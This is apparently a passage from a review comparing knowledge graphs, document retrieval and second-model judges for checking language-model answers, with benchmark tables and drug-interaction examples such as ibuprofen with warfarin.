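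These findings are consistent with the result that the stronger of two models relied more on its stated steps. A model can use written reasoning when a task requires it and skip it on easier tasks. Most paths in graph experiments have only one or two hops, which a current model can often follow without writing anything down. A short valid path is therefore particularly weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

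A pharmacist who wants to know whether ibuprofen interacts with warfarin can judge the path on its merits, however the model found it. But someone who relies on the path to predict what the model will do next needs to know whether the model used it to reach its answer. If the path only justifies an answer the model already had, correcting an error in the path may not change the model's answer to the next question.

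### Whose concepts go into the graph

People can understand a path only if they know the concepts it uses. Researchers disagree about whether existing human concepts are good enough to describe what happens inside a model.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing human words aren't enough to understand AI. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human name. One example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players. They suggest that the move came from a pattern people had never thought of. In chess, researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

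Hewitt and colleagues also warn that familiar names encourage people to see what they expect. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The same problem arises when someone maps a model's hidden states to a graph entry called "anticoagulant", because the model's category might be closer to "drugs that usually come with warnings".

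Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can't communicate well about new concepts without short names, though they accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, if necessary in a long paragraph. A name like "house" also combines with other words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse", which a paragraph can't easily do. Hewitt and colleagues disagree with the objection that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once machines can do things that people can't.

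Their best examples are game programs, and AlphaZero learned without studying human play. Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts may overlap much more with ours. The chess experiment also suggests that the gap between human and machine concepts is smaller than it seems. If people can learn a machine's concept, they can name it and add it to a graph. But they first have to discover that it is missing, and comparing a model's output with the existing graph won't reveal that.

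The argument for choosing concepts in advance is that their meanings are stable and shared. Shani points out that human concepts stay much the same from one encounter to the next and from one person to another, so people can use them to communicate. The features that researchers find inside a model can differ between training runs. "Anticoagulant" has an agreed medical definition that doesn't change when a developer retrains a model, so auditors can use it to compare two versions.

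But somebody has to choose whose definition to use, and Shani observes that developers rarely make this choice explicitly. Many patients, for example, call both warfarin and aspirin "blood thinners", but pharmacologists class only warfarin as an anticoagulant because aspirin works by a different mechanism. A safety rule written for anticoagulants would therefore miss a patient who takes aspirin to prevent clots, even though that patient might expect a rule about blood thinners to apply.

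Shani also warns that fixing concepts too early may erase distinctions that a model would otherwise learn. This could happen with the relation *interacts with*. Ibuprofen is risky with warfarin unless a doctor agrees, whereas paracetamol causes problems mainly at higher doses over several days. If the graph has only one relation for interactions, its editors must either give paracetamol the same link as ibuprofen or omit paracetamol's link.

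As with factual errors, a test built from the same graph wouldn't reveal the damage. A model that had learned the difference between the two drugs would score no higher on the test and might score lower. Shani leaves open whether larger models or further training would reduce this problem. Editors can split a relation once they know it is too broad, but they will probably have to learn this from patients, doctors or other texts.

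## Does a graph do better than checking against text or asking another model?

A program can check the claim "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" by looking for a relevant triple in a graph, searching medical documents for a relevant passage, or asking a second language model whether the claim is true. The document search usually uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software splits documents into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question and gives them to a language model.

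| | Knowledge graph | Documents | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence a person can inspect | A triple or path | A passage | The model's stated reasons |
| Work in advance | Building and updating the graph | Collecting and indexing documents | None |
| Work for each claim | Matching the claim to the graph, then a fast lookup | A search, then a model reads the passages | A model reads the claim |
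| Correcting a mistake | Edit the triple | Replace every passage that repeats it | Change the prompt or retrain |

A fair comparison would give each method the same facts, the same language model and the same budget, but few studies do all three. If the graph records an interaction that the documents omit, for example, a better result for the graph shows only that it had better information. The budget should include building the graph, which can take thousands of calls to a language model before anyone asks a question.

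### The same facts as a graph and as text

Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026), in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, came close to holding the facts and the model fixed. They used a biomedical collection with written descriptions of 129,000 entities and a graph of 8.1 million relations among them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered questions written by people, and its top answer was right this often:

| What the model could use | Top answer correct |
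|---|---|
| Descriptions | 61.5% |
| Descriptions with each entity's direct relations added as text | 69.7% |
| Graph search only | 13.8% |
| Descriptions and graph search | 64.2% |
| Repeated searches of the descriptions | 68.8% |
| Repeated searches of the descriptions and the graph | 60.6% |

Adding the graph's facts to the descriptions as text raised the score by 8 points, and worked better than combining the descriptions with graph search. The difference was only six questions, assuming the test had 109, as the scores imply. But when the model could search repeatedly, access to the graph nearly doubled the tokens used per question, from 237,000 to 466,000, and accuracy fell.

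The very low score for graph search alone is weak evidence of how well exact database queries would perform. The graph search collected up to 100 paths around each entity named in the question, whereas a query could have returned only the entities that met every condition.

The best source also depends on the questions. *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) reports these accuracy figures for Llama 4 Scout:

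| Source of facts | CWQ | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's memory, reasoning step by step | 64.4% | 45.3% | 11.7% |
| Wikipedia passages | 61.5% | 48.3% | 16.6% |
| Graph search (Think-on-Graph) | 66.0% | 48.6% | 10.7% |
| Graph built from the model's memory | 68.1% | 48.3% | 14.1% |

Graph search helped slightly on CWQ, whose questions come from Freebase, while Wikipedia passages lowered the score. On SimpleQA, which asks short questions about obscure facts, the passages helped and graph search didn't. A graph built from the model's own memory, with no outside facts, did best on CWQ. So some of a graph's benefit may come from organizing what the model already knows, which improves answers but gives an overseer no independent way to check them.

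### Using a graph to find passages

A graph can also serve as an index to documents. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?*, built EffiRAG, which uses extracted entities and relations to find relevant passages, then also gives the model the original text. They compared it with text-only search on 120 questions that required combining several documents. The same model wrote all the answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

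EffiRAG beat the strongest text-only method on 43 questions, lost on 21 and had no consistent result on 56. The graph brought a moderate improvement but almost tripled the cost of indexing the documents and answering the questions, from $0.15 with text search to $0.41 with EffiRAG.

The original passages mattered much more. In a related version of the system, Zhang and colleagues removed the passages and left only the graph's entities and relations. The judge preferred the version with passages in 195 of 240 comparisons. They note that a short relation can omit dates, negation and conditions.

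Following links can also bring in irrelevant text. In tests reported in *LinearRAG* (2025), graph-based systems found somewhat more of the necessary evidence than ordinary text search, but their context relevance was 37% to 55%, compared with 63% for text search. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) found that letting a model search repeatedly compensates for some of the weaknesses of text search. Graph-based search still did better on questions requiring several steps, but text search remained competitive on general questions and took fewer resources to set up.

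### GraphRAG and summaries made without a graph

Some questions concern a whole collection, such as "What do these podcasts say about privacy laws?" Microsoft's GraphRAG system, described in *From Local to Global* (2024), answers them in four steps:

1. A language model extracts entities and relations from every passage.
2. An algorithm groups closely linked entities into communities.
3. The model writes a summary of each community.
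4. The model drafts a partial answer from each batch of summaries and merges the drafts.

The study included a control that drafted and merged answers in the same way but worked directly from the source text. With the best level of community summary for each dataset, a language model judged the graph-based answers more comprehensive than the control's in 57% of comparisons on podcasts and 64% on news.

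A second analysis counted the distinct factual claims in the answers:

| Method | Podcasts | News |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, range across four levels of summary | 32.2–32.5 | 31.6–34.2 |
| Source text, no graph | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Ordinary text search | 26.5 | 25.2 |

As Liu and colleagues note, this analysis found no significant difference between the graph-based summaries and those made without a graph. Most of GraphRAG's advantage over ordinary search therefore seems to come from covering the whole collection. Ordinary search could also read less text, only about 8,000 tokens per question. Counting the claims doesn't show whether they were true.

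The graph reduced how much text the model had to process for each question. For the podcasts, the highest-level summaries contained about 27,000 tokens, compared with a million for the full text. Building the index took 281 minutes, so this reduction matters most when people ask many questions about a collection that rarely changes.

### Checking single facts with both sources

Most of these studies measure answer quality, but *Schema-Aware Planning with Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (Ma, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tests fact-checking directly. Its system, SHARP, uses the language model Qwen3-Max to decide whether a triple is true. SHARP can look up definitions, neighbouring facts and paths in Wikidata, and search Wikipedia and the web. Half of the test triples were false, made by replacing one entity with another of the same type.

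| Evidence available | FB15K-237 (from Freebase) | Wikidata5M |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and text | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Text only | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| Graph only | 75.7% | 80.5% |

Each source clearly added something. The graph is good for exposing mismatched categories, such as a triple that places a species of rat in a genus of plants, and text can supply facts that the graph lacks. Comparing the two is less fair, because Ma and colleagues hid the triple being tested from the graph tools but not from the web search. SHARP's planning and worked examples also assume that it has both kinds of tool, so removing one may hurt performance beyond the loss of that source's information.

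The study also shows how well language models judge facts without looking anything up. GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max were right 74% to 78% of the time, and prompting a model to reason step by step raised accuracy to about 81%. On FB15K-237, that was better than SHARP with only one kind of evidence. But without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max rejected 40% to 47% of the true triples in Wikidata5M, which contains many obscure facts. SHARP with both kinds of evidence rejected 11%. A guardrail that relies on a model's memory could therefore block many true statements about rare drugs.

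SHARP is slow and fairly expensive for checking one fact. On FB15K-237, it used about 23,000 input tokens and cost 1.1 cents per triple. The reported time of 1.86 seconds is an average over 50 checks running in parallel, so one check could take about a minute and a half. Its explanations also need checking, because the recorded evidence supported only 84 of 100 correct verdicts.

### Checking medical answers against guidelines

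*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks medical answers against text, without a graph. The program splits an answer into single statements, typically about seven. For each statement, it retrieves seven passages from clinical guidelines and asks GPT-4o whether the statement is true. It rewrites false statements, checks them again up to three times and then revises the answer.

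Medical experts reviewed the results:

| Questions | False statements caught | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the method | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer, new questions | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cancer cases | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

Vladika and colleagues' program missed about half of the false statements on the three sets not used for tuning, but it wrongly flagged no more than 4% of the correct statements on any set. Alber and colleagues' graph-based screen caught 92% of harmful passages but flagged more than half of the acceptable ones. These results can't settle whether text or a graph is the better source, because the two studies used different material and many of Vladika and colleagues' questions came from the guidelines that their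 program searched. The results do show that checking against text needn't produce as many false alarms as Alber and colleagues' screen did.

The program also treats the patient's question as evidence, so it can accept "This patient takes warfarin" if that is in the question, even though no guideline mentions the patient. It explains a statement by pointing to a guideline passage. Its first choice was the right passage 75% of the time, and its top three included the right one 92% of the time. The whole process uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the original answer.

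Vladika and colleagues compared this with a method called self-refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer. The table shows the gain in score on AMEGA, a test of how well answers follow medical guidelines:

| Model | Checking against guidelines | Self-refine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.1 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +4.4 | +0.8 |

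Self-refine did significantly better for GPT-4o, while guideline checking did much better for the small Llama model. The differences for the two Gemini models were not significant. AMEGA awards points for meeting a list of criteria, so an answer can score higher by adding missing advice as well as by removing errors. Self-refine can add that advice, but a program that checks existing statements is unlikely to.

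A separate judge model could avoid some of the original model's mistakes, but closely related models often make the same ones, as Li found with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. A judge with access to the evidence isn't reliably better or worse than a specialized graph checker. GPT-5-mini, used as such a judge, had mixed results against KG-Guard.

### Do the gains survive newer models?

Many graph methods compare well with models that are now old. *GraphWalker* (2026) still tests its method mainly against systems based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. In its tests, giving GPT-4o-mini access to Freebase raised its score from 45.5% to 63.4% on CWQ and from 47.1% to 79.6% on WebQSP.

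Newer models have less need for a graph on CWQ, the harder of these benchmarks. *Explore-over-Graph* reports that GPT-4 scored 55.5% without a graph, while GPT-5.5 scored 74.0%, close to the 75.8% that GCR achieved with a graph and GPT-4o-mini. Scores without a graph rose much less on WebQSP, from 76.4% for GPT-4 to 79.1% for GPT-5.5 and 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, all well below GCR's 92.6%. GCR's more lenient scoring may explain part of this gap.

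Baseline scores can differ between studies by as much as the gains those studies report. *Explore-over-Graph* reports 76.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo on WebQSP without a graph, whereas Luo and colleagues reported 59% for ChatGPT. A graph method could therefore appear to gain 17 points just from being compared with the lower baseline.

The graph can also limit accuracy. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) examined the parts of Freebase that researchers commonly supply with CWQ questions and found that, for 19.3% of the test questions, those parts contained no reachable correct answer. A system restricted to them can't answer more than 80.7% of the questions correctly, however good its language model is.

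*Explore-over-Graph* reports that its method outperforms comparable graph methods with several language models when facts are missing. This supports its way of handling missing facts, but it doesn't show that a graph works better than text. None of the direct comparisons of graph and text described here used the strongest models of late 2026 on WebQSP or CWQ.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, gave four models access to PrimeKG, a public biomedical graph. None of the models improved significantly on medical exam questions. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 92.7% alone and 92.0% when an agent could query the graph. The researchers work for a graph-database company, so this finding went against their commercial interest.

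Another test used invented drugs and diseases, which no model could have learned about. GPT-5.2 scored 21.3% alone, roughly what guessing would give, and 100% with the graph. Some new facts are easier. On 13 drugs approved in 2026, the models were right about 84% of the time without help, often because part of a drug's name indicates what it treats.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, 2026) found gains from using a graph on more specialized facts. When GPT-5.1 wrote database queries instead of answering from memory, its accuracy rose from 92% to 95% on one-hop questions and from 80% to 88% on longer ones. Llama 3 stayed at 55% on the longer questions, probably because its queries more often returned the wrong result. A stronger model can therefore benefit more from a graph if it writes better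 queries.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The test had only 150 questions, and the correct answers came from the graphs, so a model with access to the graphs had a built-in advantage. Some of the percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of questions. For example, 95% of the 50 one-hop questions would be 47.5.

### Which tasks suit each method?

A graph is most useful when a question has exact conditions and needs a complete answer. Suppose a hospital wants every painkiller on its approved list that has a recorded interaction with an anticoagulant. A database query can return all of them, but a model reading retrieved material may overlook some. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the retrieved material included 83.5% of the correct entities, but the model's answers included only 47.9%.

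The lookup is also fast. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru measured about a millisecond for a simple query on an entity with 20,000 links. Sarabadani and colleagues' system took 1.5 seconds per question when GPT-5.1 wrote the query, while the model took 1.2 seconds to answer directly. A graph therefore saves the most time when software can use a prewritten query.

Private and frequently used facts also suit a graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru put 40 invented facts into documents and asked two questions about each. Giving a language model the right passage and storing the facts in a graph both produced 100% accuracy. The passage method called the model for all 80 questions, while the graph method used 40 calls to extract the facts and then answered repeat questions with a fixed query. The graph also recorded that each fact came from a document, which helps an auditor. But the test supplied the correct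 passage, so it didn't measure how often a document search would fail. And if people asked about each fact only once, the graph would save no calls.

Text works better than a graph for advice with conditions, subjects that no graph covers well, and questions that people rarely repeat. A passage keeps the conditions that a simple triple would leave out, such as the NHS's limits on taking paracetamol with warfarin. If the NHS revises its page, a hospital can index the new version without redesigning any relations. It still has to remove old copies, because a search could otherwise retrieve them.

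A second model is the easiest of the three to set up, and it can judge things that neither the graph nor the text states, such as whether a valid path or a retrieved passage answers the question. For an obscure drug, it should be given the triple or passage to judge from, because its own recall is least reliable there.
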